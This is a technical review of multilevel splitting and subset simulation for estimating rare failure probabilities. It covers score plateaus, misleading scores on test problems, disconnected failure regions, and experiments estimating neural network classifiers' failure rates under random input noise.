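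Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, derives three unbiased corrections. One discards all r tied particles together, requires their replacements to score strictly higher, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − r/N. Another lets replacements land on the plateau, counts all R discards made there, and multiplies by (N − 1)/(N − 1 + R). The last gives every particle a random label between 0 and 1 and uses it to rank tied particles. This restores the Poisson law and the simple formula. For the plateau of 95% and 1,000 particles, his formulas give:

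| Treatment of ties | Factor for the plateau | Relative standard error | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As distinct, replacements strictly higher | 0.39 | biased | 950 |
| As distinct, replacements may tie | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | biased | 19,000 |
| Discard all tied particles together | 0.05 on average | 14% | 950 |
| Let replacements tie and count repeats | 0.05 on average | 3% | 19,000 |
| Random labels | 0.05 on average | 5% | 19,000 |

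Counting repeats gives the smallest error, but it needs 20 times as many replacements as discarding all ties. With the same number of replacements, those two methods are equally accurate, and random labels need about three times as many replacements to match their accuracy.

Walter tested the corrections on a simulated random process where the probability to be estimated was 0.068 and about 60% of samples tied at the lowest score. Over 10,000 runs with N = 300, each corrected estimator averaged 0.068. The uncorrected estimators were clearly wrong. By the formulas above, they should settle near 0.094 and 0.037.

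Discarding all tied particles can leave nothing to copy. If a share Δ of the probability lies above the plateau, all N particles land on the plateau with probability (1 − Δ)^N. With Δ = 0.001 and 1,000 particles, this happens in 37% of runs, and those runs return zero. The estimate is still right on average only because the other runs come out too high. With Δ = 0.01, about ten particles survive, and the next population consists of roughly a hundred copies of each. Unless the kernel moves the copies well apart, the later factors are estimated from about ten independent inputs.

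The error grows when a score has many plateaus. Walter's second test used a logical formula with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 clauses. The score was the number of clauses satisfied, and success meant satisfying all of them, which a random assignment does with probability 6 × 10⁻²⁰. At some counts, only about 1% of the assignments that had reached that count satisfied more clauses. With 1,000 particles, one such step adds an error of about 32% if the algorithm discards all ties. Counting repeats gave a total relative standard error of about 18%, from some 170,000 draws. Walter computed all the estimates from the same runs, so the method that discards all ties could still start its kernel moves from the larger pool of samples. That method would probably have done worse on its own.

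### The same problem in nested sampling

Plateaus also occur in nested sampling, which computes the average of a likelihood function over a prior distribution. Like splitting, it keeps a set of points, repeatedly discards the one with the lowest likelihood, and draws a replacement with a higher one. To compute the average, it estimates how much prior probability remains after each step. This estimate corresponds to the running product in splitting. Schneider and Wacker (2020) proved in *Nested Sampling And Likelihood Plateaus* that the usual assumption behind the estimate fails when a plateau holds a non-negligible share of the prior.

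When q of n points tie, ordinary nested sampling multiplies the remaining probability by e^(−q/n) instead of 1 − q/n. *Nested sampling with plateaus* (Fowlie, Handley and Su, 2020) corrects this by removing the tied points one by one without replacing them, and adjusting the shrinkage at each step for the falling number of points. The method then refills the set with points above the plateau. The shrinkage factors multiply to 1 − q/(n + 1), which is 0.051 for 950 ties among 1,000 points.

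This correction needs only the recorded scores, so a user can apply it to a finished run, provided that replacements had to score strictly higher than the points they replaced. Fowlie and colleagues checked it on a problem where two-thirds of the prior lies on a plateau at zero likelihood and the ordinary method overestimates the answer by a factor of about 1.5. Over 1,000 runs with 500 points each, the corrected method's estimates centred on the exact value. Of the seven software packages they reviewed in 2020, only two handled plateaus during the run, both with random labels.

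They also explain why labels can make sampling inefficient. Partway through a plateau, a new point may lie anywhere on it, as long as its label beats the current one. When only 1% of the plateau's probability remains, 99% of the labels fail, so the sampler rejects nearly every point it proposes there. Samplers that narrow their search as the run proceeds can confine themselves to one part of the plateau and give a wrong answer. Fowlie and colleagues suggest treating the label as an extra input variable, so the search can narrow in the label alone. Labels built from the input itself, such as a hash of its coordinates, fail in discrete problems because identical inputs get identical labels.

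None of these repairs helps if a broad plateau surrounds a small region of higher scores and no point has landed in that region. The tied points then give no information about where the region is or whether it exists.

### Jumps

A plateau causes the most trouble just below failure. Suppose that an input scores −1 or more with probability 10⁻³, that no harmless input scores above −1, and that one in 100,000 of the inputs at −1 or more fails. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁸. Three rounds that each keep a tenth of the particles bring the run to −1, but the score has no intermediate values to split the last factor of 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 particles, 99% of runs would find no failure. Estimating that factor to within 10% takes about ten million draws from the inputs at −1 or more, as many as direct Monte Carlo would need for the same factor. Splitting still helps, because direct Monte Carlo on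 the whole problem would need ten billion draws.

Random labels correct how the estimate accounts for tied scores, but they don't indicate which inputs are closer to failure. For a factor of 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 particles, the Poisson formula gives an error of 11%, but by Walter's formulas the run would need about 100 million draws to clear the plateau.

A gap in the scores causes no problem in theory if there is no plateau below it. If the scores of harmless inputs vary continuously up to −1, adaptive levels can get closer and closer to −1 until failures make up a large share of the population. Fixed levels can't do this unless the user happens to place some of them very close to −1. The kernel must also be able to move from harmless inputs near −1 to failing ones, which is difficult in the brightness example.

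The most direct remedy is a finer score. Suppose a system of ten image classifiers fails only if all ten mislabel an image. The number of wrong labels can take only eleven values. A finer score is the smallest of the ten logit margins, where each margin is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. This score reaches zero exactly when all ten classifiers are wrong, and almost any change to the image changes it. Computing it requires the networks' logits, not just their labels. It also depends only on the classifier furthest from being fooled, so an image that fools nine classifiers can score lower than one that fools none but comes close with all ten.

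A secondary score avoids that problem by keeping the count and breaking ties with another quantity, such as the total distance to zero of the margins that are still negative. The failure event is unchanged because the count always takes precedence. If the secondary score ranks the tied inputs well, it can split a factor of 10⁻⁵ into five factors of a tenth. With 1,000 particles and 20 kernel moves, that takes about 100,000 scores for an ideal error of 21%, while direct sampling needs 2.2 million draws for the same error. However, the method has to compute a second function for every input, and if that function ranks the tied inputs badly, the kernel explores the wrong part of the plateau.

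When no better score is available, Fowlie and colleagues suggest adding points just before the plateau until enough of them lie above it. This is reliable but takes many draws, about 1,000/Δ to get 1,000 points above a step of probability Δ.

Smoothing replaces a stepped score with a continuous one, for instance by averaging the score over 20 slightly altered copies of the input, which takes 20 times as much computation. Averaging also shifts the boundary of the failure set, so the original score must still decide what counts as a failure, and every failure must rank above every harmless input. Walter compared his method of counting repeats with an existing smoothed method for the logical formula, which replaces the count with a continuous variable. At about the same number of samples, the smoothed method had a relative standard error of 33%, against 18% for his. In theory, the smoothed method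 should have reached 12%. He attributes the shortfall to imperfect sampling, because the smoothed problem can be harder for the kernel and his own method keeps all earlier samples as starting points for new moves.

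## Misleading scores on test problems with known answers

A score can be free of plateaus and jumps and still lead particles away from the most likely failures. This happens when high-scoring states seldom end in failure and most failures start from low-scoring states. Nobody knows the true failure probability of a real network, so a user can't tell that an estimate is wrong. Researchers have therefore built small problems with known answers to find out how misleading a score can be.

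### Two routes to failure

Suppose 10% of all trajectories enter a state A, which has a score of 0.9 and a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing. Another 0.1% enter a state B, which has a score of 0.2 and a 10⁻³ chance of failing. The rest score 0.1 and never fail, and failure scores 1. The failure probability is 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶, and 99.99% of it comes from B.

Suppose a run starts with 1,000 trajectories and sets the first level at 0.5. About 100 trajectories are in A and pass the level. On average one is in B, and the algorithm discards it unless it fails. The run continues with copies of the trajectories in A, correctly estimates their chance of failing, and returns about 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten thousand times too low.

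In about one run in a thousand, a trajectory in the initial sample passes through B and fails. It scores 1 and survives the level, so the run returns about 10⁻³, which is a thousand times too high. The average over all runs is still right, because 0.001 × 10⁻³ is 10⁻⁶.

There is a 90% chance that 100 runs would all give estimates of about 10⁻¹⁰. Reducing the relative standard error of the average to 10% takes about 100,000 runs, which start from 100 million trajectories in total. Direct Monte Carlo needs the same number of trajectories, so the score does not help with failures through B.

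Moving the first level down to 0.15 helps a little. A trajectory in B then survives one more round and gets about ten copies, so about 1% of runs return 10⁻⁴. Swapping the scores of A and B helps far more, because the algorithm would then copy the trajectories in B. An error of 10% would take about 100 initial visits to B, or 100,000 trajectories, plus the computation for the later levels. The score here ranks the useful trajectories below the useless ones, whereas the score in the earlier driving example tied them.

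### Breitung's counterexamples

Single-input problems can mislead in the same way. Engineers who use Subset Simulation to estimate how often structures fail usually test it on simple shapes. Breitung built harder ones in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), and the journal version (2019) is subtitled *Counterexamples*. His inputs are two standard normal numbers, x and y. He used 500 samples per level and kept a tenth of them. His functions fall to zero at failure, so their negatives serve as scores.

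In the simplest case the input fails if x is above 4 or y is above 5. The score is the larger of two parts:

- The x part is 0.1x − 0.85 up to x = 3.5, and x − 4 beyond that.
- The y part is y − 2.3 up to y = 2, and 0.1y − 0.5 beyond that.

Near the centre, where nearly all the initial samples lie, the y part rises ten times as fast as the x part. Further out the rates reverse. The normal distribution gives the probability of passing each level on either side:

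| Level | Through x | Through y | Share through x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.685 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 48% |
| −0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 0.6% |
| −0.3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 0.5% |
| −0.2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 5% |
| −0.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0 (failure) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |

Nearly all failures come through x, but at the level −0.3, halfway up, only one particle in 200 is on the x side. Even with perfect sampling, a population of 500 would have two or three of them. A run that loses them estimates a failure probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

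*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) reuses this function as a benchmark and confirms the true probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 10⁸ direct samples. It tests a different algorithm, but most runs also underestimated the probability at first.

Breitung also tested two scores for the same failure set. The input fails if x is above 5 or y is below −4, which again has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Subset Simulation came close to this value when the score was the larger of x − 5 and −y − 4. He then replaced −y − 4 with an S-shaped logistic function that is also zero at y = −4. He reports that the samples then gathered near x = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

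The printed formula can't have had this effect. Near the centre, its y part is about −0.5 and its x part about −5, so the larger of the two is the y part, which leads to the right region. The reported numbers presumably come from a differently scaled version. Rescaling one part of a combined score can still change the order of the inputs, although rescaling the whole score never does.

The input distribution can also make a score misleading. In another test, y is normal up to 3.5 but has a much heavier tail beyond that, and the score is proportional to 1.5x² + y² minus a constant. The failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from large values of y. Near the centre, x contributes more to the score, and in the run that Breitung plots, the samples moved out along x, where failures have a probability of less than 10⁻⁸.

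### Disconnected level sets

The set of inputs that score above a level can consist of separate pieces, and a connected piece can split as the level rises. The kernel rejects any move that ends below the level, so a particle can reach another piece only by jumping the whole gap in one move.

Such jumps are practically impossible for an ordinary kernel. For example, if the score is the absolute value of a single normal number and the level is 3, the islands are the numbers above 3 and those below −3. The kernel that Guyader and colleagues used adds noise of size 0.3 and rescales. From 3, its probability of jumping to the other island is less than 10⁻⁹⁰. Larger moves could cross, but the kernel would reject nearly all of them because most would land between the islands.

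Once the islands separate, only discarding and copying can change how many particles each island has. If an island holds 2% of the probability above a level and 50 particles survive at that level, about 36% of runs have no survivors on that island and can't return to it.

In another of Breitung's tests, the score is |xy| − 15, which gives four identical failure regions, one in each quadrant, with a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In 50 runs, Subset Simulation found all four regions nine times, three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and a single region once. Missing regions should not cause the failure probability to be underestimated in this test, although Breitung concludes that it will. By symmetry, a particle has the same chance of reaching the next level in any quadrant, so a run confined to one quadrant still estimates the right conditional probabilities. Such a run does miss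 three of the four kinds of failure, which matters to anyone who wants examples of the failures as well as their probability. The estimate goes wrong when the islands differ, for example when particles survive in a wide island with few failures but die out in a small one with many.

*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) attributes the problem to the shape of the input space or to the score, and proposes a modified algorithm. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) still describe several separate dominant failure regions as a prominent challenge.

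Trajectory problems need no kernel, but most of the copying can be wasted when the failure sets are separate. *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets* (Wadman, Crommelin and Frank, 2014) simulates a number that random noise moves around two resting points, −2 and 2. The number starts at −2, and the rare event is reaching either 4 or −6 within ten time units. Ten million direct samples gave a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻³ for reaching 4, and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for reaching −6 without ever reaching 4.

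Their natural score was the larger of the fractions of the distance covered to each target. Since −6 is closer to the start than 4, a small move to the left scores higher than an equal move to the right. Of the 100 trajectories that reached the lowest level, 67 did so on the left, but only 8 were on the left at the next level and none at the last two. The squared relative error was 0.069, more than twice the bound of 0.031 that holds if every state on a level has the same chance of reaching the next. In a harder version with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the squared relative error was 15 times the bound for that version, so the relative standard error was about 120% instead of at most 31%.

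Their remedy is to run the algorithm once for each target, using a separate score for each. The run for −6 discards any trajectory that reaches 4, so the two estimates can be added without double counting. In the harder version, the sum had a relative standard error of about 22%. The method requires knowing the separate failure sets in advance.

### One target, two channels

A single failure set can also have several routes leading to it. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, simulated a particle that random forces push around a landscape with two valleys. The particle starts in the left valley, and the rare event is reaching the bottom of the right valley before falling back to the bottom of the left one. Two channels connect the valleys. The upper channel runs through a shallow basin well above the straight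 line joining the valleys, and the lower one runs over a pass just below that line. In the hardest case in their tables, the event has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and about three quarters of the successful trajectories use the upper channel.

They compared three scores: the distance from the left valley, the closeness to the right valley, and the horizontal position. Each run used 100 trajectories, and they made six million runs per score. Two of the scores gave these results:

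| | Distance from the left valley | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an estimate above zero | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, runs with successes only through the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate of the upper-only runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average estimate of the lower-only runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The average estimates agree, as they should by the unbiasedness theorem. But with the horizontal score, a typical run reaches only the lower channel and returns less than a third of the true value. About one successful run in 2,500 reaches only the upper channel and returns an estimate thousands of times larger. The 1,000 largest of six million estimates made up about four fifths of the average with the horizontal score, compared with about a quarter with the distance score.

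The better score also gave estimates of zero more often. Its value in the upper basin is already close to the stopping threshold, so trajectories linger there, and their copies often fall back to the left valley. The share of runs with a positive estimate is therefore a poor measure of a score's quality.

In another landscape, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues could change the number of routes with one parameter. With a single route, four different scores had very similar errors. With two symmetric routes, the horizontal score gave much noisier estimates than the other three, although the event's probability was about the same as with one route. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues attribute the noise to the second route rather than to the rarity of the event, because the horizontal score, unlike the other three, treats the two routes differently.

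### Scores that depend on time

A score that ignores the time left before a deadline can also mislead. Bréhier and Lelièvre designed a time-dependent score for a process that fails if its value x is above a at time T. At time t, the score is x − a if the process is below a, and t/T if it is above. The levels up to zero select trajectories that exceed a at some time. The levels from zero to 1 then select those that are above a at later and later times, whether they stayed above it or returned.

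The time-dependent score was tested on a process that drifts back towards zero, with a threshold a = 3.2, a deadline of 8 and a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The test consisted of 10,000 runs of 100 trajectories each. With the plain score x, 57% of runs gave an estimate of zero, because their trajectories had crossed a and come back. The time-dependent score never gave an estimate of zero, but it was only slightly more accurate, with a relative standard error of about 1.3 for a single run, compared with 1.6 for the plain score and 0.36 for the committor in the limit of many trajectories.

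The result was starker for a process with a steady downward drift, where the failure probability was 7.7 × 10⁻¹³. Each run had 1,000 trajectories. About 99% of the runs with the plain score returned zero. The time-dependent score always gave a positive estimate, but its standard deviation was about nine times the true probability. A user can see from a zero that something is wrong, but not from a positive estimate that is far too low.

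Bréhier and Lelièvre also ran a process without drift at several noise strengths, where they could compare the variance with the best possible value:

| True probability | Variance divided by the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 23 |
| 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | about 540 |

The score is nearly perfect for common events and gets steadily worse as they become rarer. Users often check a score on an easier version of a problem, where direct Monte Carlo can supply the answer. This table shows that passing such a check is weak evidence that the score will work for much rarer events.

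### Warning signs

The most obvious sign of a bad score is disagreement between independent runs. Even with the committor as the score, though, estimates vary between runs and are skewed. With 100 trajectories and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the median run is about 11% too low. Breitung made 500 runs on a standard test problem and found that the estimates were far from normally distributed but their logarithms were roughly normal, so he recommends building confidence intervals from the logarithms. But taking logarithms also reduces the influence of rare large estimates, which are the only ones that reveal state B in the two-route example. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of a good score, since 100 runs in that example will usually agree on the wrong answer.

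A stronger check is to compare estimates from several scores. For trajectories, every valid score gives the right answer on average, so Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues recommend adding runs until the confidence intervals for the different scores overlap. At an even lower noise level than in the table, six million runs were not enough for this, so they concluded that none of the estimates was reliable yet. The check fails if all the scores miss the same part of the probability. In the two-channel test, without the 1,000 largest estimates, the average is 9 × 10⁻¹² for the closeness score and 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ for the horizontal score, both about six times too low.

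Users can also count how many of the initial trajectories still have descendants at the end. In one run with the horizontal score, all 20 final trajectories descended from two of the originals, so the run contained far less independent information than one would expect from its size. A high count can also be misleading. In the two-route example, about 100 originals survive the first level, but all of them are in A. For single inputs, a low count may do no harm, because a good kernel makes copies nearly independent of their parents.

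The kernel's acceptance rate falls when the region above the level becomes narrow compared with the size of the moves. Shrinking the moves hides this drop, so users need to monitor the move size as well. Neither measurement can detect a missing island, because the kernel accepts most moves from the middle of a large island regardless of how many other islands there are.

Levels that rise more and more slowly may mean that the particles are stuck. Breitung describes a test by Au and Wang in which the samples move toward the failure region but do not spread far enough to reach it. Au and Wang suggest plotting the estimated probability against the level and looking for sharp bends. In Breitung's example with two parts, a run that follows y would show a bend, because the levels rise by about 0.42 in its second round and by less than 0.08 in each later round. But replacing the score with an increasing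 function of itself can remove this bend or create a new one without changing any step of the run. A bend is therefore a reason to examine the run more closely, but a smooth curve does not rule out stuck particles.

### How typical the counterexamples are

The usual demonstrations of Subset Simulation are much easier. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) uses two normal inputs and defines failure as their sum exceeding 9, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The score is the sum, so every level set is a single half-plane, and the most likely path to each level is also the start of the most likely path to failure.

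In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (2017), Yang, Cao and colleagues defend subset simulation, which one of them, Au, introduced with Beck in 2001. They call it robust and efficient, but also address the problem that engineers can write the functions for a system's components in different forms, and propose an improvement.

Breitung concedes to the method's defenders that it can give good estimates in the right circumstances, and that larger samples would solve all his examples. With 10,000 particles instead of 500, his example with two parts would have about 47 particles on the x side at the level −0.3, and a run would be unlikely to lose them all. But he replies that a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to enlarge the sample, and that someone can always construct a harder case. On how common such problems are, he quotes the reliability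 engineer Rackwitz, who wrote that multiple critical points are "not as infrequent as one might wish".

Neither side's examples show how often a score misleads on a neural network. The counterexamples above have one or two dimensions, while an image has thousands of pixels. Two islands that are separate in a plane may be connected through another dimension, which would help the kernel. But a larger space may also contain many more routes to failure that the score misses. The toy scores were also chosen either to work or to fail, whereas a network's margins come from training.

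Large networks also allow far fewer runs. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues could show that the horizontal score was misleading because simulating their particle takes almost no compute, which let them do millions of runs. Someone testing a large network may manage ten. With the horizontal score, there is a more than 99% chance that none of ten successful runs would be dominated by the upper channel.

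## Experiments with logit margins

Breitung and others designed the scores in their test problems by hand. A neural network classifier supplies a score of its own, the logit margin from the cat-and-dog example. In symbols, for an input x whose original label is c, it is

s(x) = max_{k≠c} z_k(x) − z_c(x)

where z_k(x) is the logit of class k. Ordinary networks compute the logits as continuous functions of the input, so a tiny change to a picture makes only a small change to the margin. The margin reaches zero exactly where the label changes, so it can both define the failure and set the levels. It also costs nothing beyond the single network evaluation that a user needs anyway to find out whether the input fails.

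The margin has also been used in research on adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier err, usually by following the gradient of a loss function. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses the margin as its score and relates it to the usual loss in that literature. Success in attacks is only partial evidence that the margin is a good score for splitting, because an attack needs to find only one failure, while splitting has to reach the main kinds of failure in proportion to their probability. A loss that always led to the same small set of failures could work very well for attacks but give a poor estimate of the failure probability.

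### Softmax probability and cross-entropy

The obvious alternatives to the logit margin use the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). An input could be scored by the cross-entropy loss −log p_c, which grows as the probability p_c of the original label falls, or by the largest wrong-class probability minus p_c. Tit and colleagues allow the second option, writing that the margin may use "predicted probabilities (or logits)", but they do not compare the two.

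With two classes, the choice of score makes no difference apart from rounding. The probability of the original class is 1/(1 + e^s) and the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^s), so each of these scores is an increasing function of the margin s, and adaptive splitting uses only the order of the scores.

With more classes, the order can change. For example, in a network with ten classes, the correct logit for picture A might exceed one competitor by 2 and the other eight by 10, while for picture B it might exceed all nine by 3.

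| Score | Picture A | Picture B | Ranked nearer to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −2 | −3 | A |
| Largest wrong probability minus correct probability | −0.76 | −0.66 | B |
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.37 | B |

Which ranking is more useful depends on how far a kernel move shifts the logits. Suppose each move changes the nine gaps by independent normal amounts. If their standard deviation is 1, A's label flips with probability 2.3% and B's with probability 1.2%, so the margin ranks them correctly. At a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities are 16% and 46%, so the softmax scores rank them correctly. In a real network the gaps tend to move together, which reduces B's disadvantage from having nine competitors.

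A threshold on cross-entropy also cannot define the failure event. When the correct class ties with another for the largest logit, the loss can lie anywhere between log 2 and log C for C classes, which is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes. An input with a loss of 0.7 may therefore be misclassified while another with a loss of 2.2 is classified correctly. A user could still guide the splitting with cross-entropy by stopping at log 2, which every failure reaches, and multiplying the estimated probability of reaching that threshold by the share of final particles that are misclassified. The difference of probabilities doesn't have this problem, because it is zero exactly when the logit margin is zero.

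### Rounding

Softmax scores also lose information to rounding. Single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, keeps 24 binary digits, so 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1. If the correct class's logit leads by more than log 2²⁴ ≈ 16.6, rounding removes the competitor's contribution to the softmax sum, and the computed probability of the correct class is exactly 1. The computed cross-entropy is then 0 and the difference of probabilities is −1. The exact threshold depends on how the software orders the arithmetic, but it is about 17.

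If the noisy copies of a picture have leads between 18 and 25, their margins all differ, so the algorithm can select the best tenth. But their probability scores are all −1, so a run with those scores stalls, as it does with the failure indicator.

Double precision only raises the limit to a logit lead of about 37. A better fix is to subtract the log-probabilities. The softmax sum cancels, so log p_k − log p_c equals z_k − z_c. A user whose software outputs only log-probabilities can therefore still recover the margin if the values have enough digits.

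Rounding also limits the margin when a network runs in a coarser number format. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for large models, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Margins computed from such logits will often tie, so the corrections for plateaus apply to them too.

### Webb and colleagues' networks

Webb and colleagues tested a small collision network with six inputs, a first layer of 40 units, a later layer of 19 and two outputs. Each property restricts the inputs to a region, and they drew inputs uniformly from that region. Splitting found violations of all 172 violable properties and correctly returned zero for the other 328.

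Splitting's speed advantage over direct Monte Carlo grows as violations become rarer. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 kernel moves per particle, each round takes ten million network evaluations. Estimating a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six rounds, or 60 million evaluations, for an ideal relative standard error of 7%. Direct Monte Carlo with 60 million samples would have an error of 13%, so the gain is modest. At 10⁻⁹, splitting takes 90 million evaluations for an error of 9%, while the same number of direct samples would usually contain no violations.

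Webb and colleagues compared splitting with the direct estimates only where the probability was above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so that 10¹⁰ samples contained at least 3,000 violations, and the two agreed closely there. Changing the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000 made no discernible difference. The number of kernel moves mattered little when the algorithm kept a tenth of the particles, but a good deal when it kept a quarter or a half.

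This experiment is the strongest evidence for the margin in their paper, because its estimates can be checked against both verification and a very large direct sample. But the network has two outputs and so only one wrong class, which leaves a single term in the margin's maximum. Cross-entropy or softmax probability would have ranked the inputs identically, so the experiment cannot show whether the margin is a better score than either.

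Their image experiments have more classes and weaker checks. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. They took ten test images and added uniform noise to every pixel up to a limit ε. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they used a DenseNet, a much larger network with about two million parameters.

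| | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 10,000 | 300 |
| Direct samples per check | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Time per direct estimate | about 20 minutes | about an hour |
| Time per splitting estimate | a few minutes | 5 to 15 minutes |

The estimated failure probability fell smoothly as ε shrank, and it matched direct estimates where failures were common enough to count. On MNIST, 250 kernel moves per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input values as MNIST and needed more moves for the same accuracy.

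The CIFAR-100 check covers only fairly common failures. Five million samples would contain 100 failures on average if the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁵, but only five if it is 10⁻⁶. Memory also limited the splitting run to 300 particles, 30 of which survive each round. Even with perfect sampling, its relative standard error would be about 39% at 10⁻⁵. An error of that size looks small on a logarithmic plot, so apparent agreement would not rule out a moderate bias.

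Webb and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in the ordinary way, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method for making networks resist small perturbations, which here targeted noise up to ε = 0.1. Over the course of training, they estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images at noise limits of ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The median probability at ε = 0.2 fell during the robust training. The network was already mostly robust at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 0.3 its robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs.

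These estimates go far below what direct sampling could check. The algorithm stopped only when the running product fell below a cutoff of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 rounds. Wong and Kolter's method can prove for some images that no failure exists within the noise limit, and the share of images proved robust this way is a lower bound on the true share. If the splitting is right, the share of images whose estimates reach the cutoff is an upper bound. Comparing the two bounds can reveal a large error but cannot confirm a probability such as 10⁻⁶⁰.

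### Certifying networks with two particles

Tit and colleagues (2021) address the simpler question of whether the failure probability p is below a critical value p_c that the user sets. They use the version of splitting that replaces one particle at a time, and they certify the network for an input if the margin has not reached zero after m replacements.

The limit m follows from the Poisson law that Guyader and colleagues proved for perfect sampling. With N particles, reaching a failure event of probability p takes about N log(1/p) replacements, or about 46 for N = 2 and p = p_c = 10⁻¹⁰. Tit and colleagues set m at 64 so that a network with a failure probability of exactly p_c is wrongly certified only 1% of the time. The limit grows with log(1/p_c), whereas the number of direct samples the same test needs grows with 1/p_c.

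Two particles are far too few to estimate p. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, a typical run makes 69 replacements and returns 2⁻⁶⁹, about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The test avoids this problem by using the number of replacements directly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 kernel moves per replacement, the test averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 network evaluations per image. Of 100 images, it certified 71% for the network MobileNet at ε = 0.02 and 50% at ε = 0.06. For the larger ResNet50, it certified 81% and 59%.

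A certificate's reliability depends on the kernel and the score, because a run whose particles get stuck below zero ends the same way as a run on a robust network. Tit and colleagues checked the reliability of their certificates on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. They tested five properties of each network, 225 cases in all, and compared the results with those of a verifier called ERAN, which settled 219 cases. Their test certified all 107 cases that ERAN had proved safe. Of the 112 cases where the property can fail, it rejected 103 and certified nine.

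They attribute the nine errors to p_c, arguing that even 10⁻⁵⁰ was not low enough. This is hard to believe because the networks have only five inputs. If the inputs are uniform over a box, a failure region of probability 10⁻⁵⁰ has sides that average 10⁻¹⁰ of the box's width, and single-precision numbers are accurate only to about 10⁻⁷. More likely, the particles never reached the failure region, although some of the verifier's violations may also lie on a boundary that has no volume. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, which fits either explanation.

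The check on MNIST was only one-sided, because it used a faster, incomplete version of ERAN that can fail to prove a safe image safe. ERAN proved 82% of images safe at ε = 0.015 and 22% at ε = 0.1, while the splitting test certified 99% and 85%. If both are right, the true share of images with no failures lies between the two figures, which are far apart at ε = 0.1.

### Following the margin's gradient

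Computing a network's gradient takes little compute and gives the small change to the input that raises the margin fastest. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses this gradient to move the particles. The method resembles splitting but replaces the hard levels with a gradually increasing penalty. Let V(x) be how far the margin is below zero, or 0 if the input x fails. At penalty strength β, the method weights each input's original probability by e^(−βV(x)). At β = 0 this gives the noise distribution, and as β grows the weight concentrates on the failures.

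Each round raises β by Δ and multiplies the running estimate by the average of e^(−ΔV) over the particles. It then discards particles with large penalties more often than others, copies the survivors and moves all of them. The moves use the gradient of the penalty, through either Langevin or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, both standard schemes. The run ends when enough particles fail, and the share that fail is the last factor in the estimate. The method chooses Δ to keep the weights fairly even, by holding the effective sample size, which is N when all N particles have equal weight, at a fixed fraction of N, usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

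This method depends on the score's values as well as the order in which it ranks inputs. Cubing the margin changes the weights and the gradient, so it changes the run, although multiplying the margin by ten has no effect because the algorithm then chooses a β ten times smaller. Softmax saturation would be worse here than in ordinary splitting. The gradient of p_c with respect to the lead is p_c(1 − p_c), about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at a lead of 17, so it would give the particles almost no direction. If all the particles had a score of exactly −1, their weights would be equal for every Δ. The rule would then allow an arbitrarily large step, and the estimate would fall to zero.

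Tit and colleagues compared four methods that use the logit margin but different samplers: the Hamiltonian and Langevin versions, a version with random moves, and Webb and colleagues' own code. They counted each gradient as two network evaluations. On a toy problem with a linear score and known probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were more accurate for the same number of evaluations, and their advantage was much larger at 10⁻¹².

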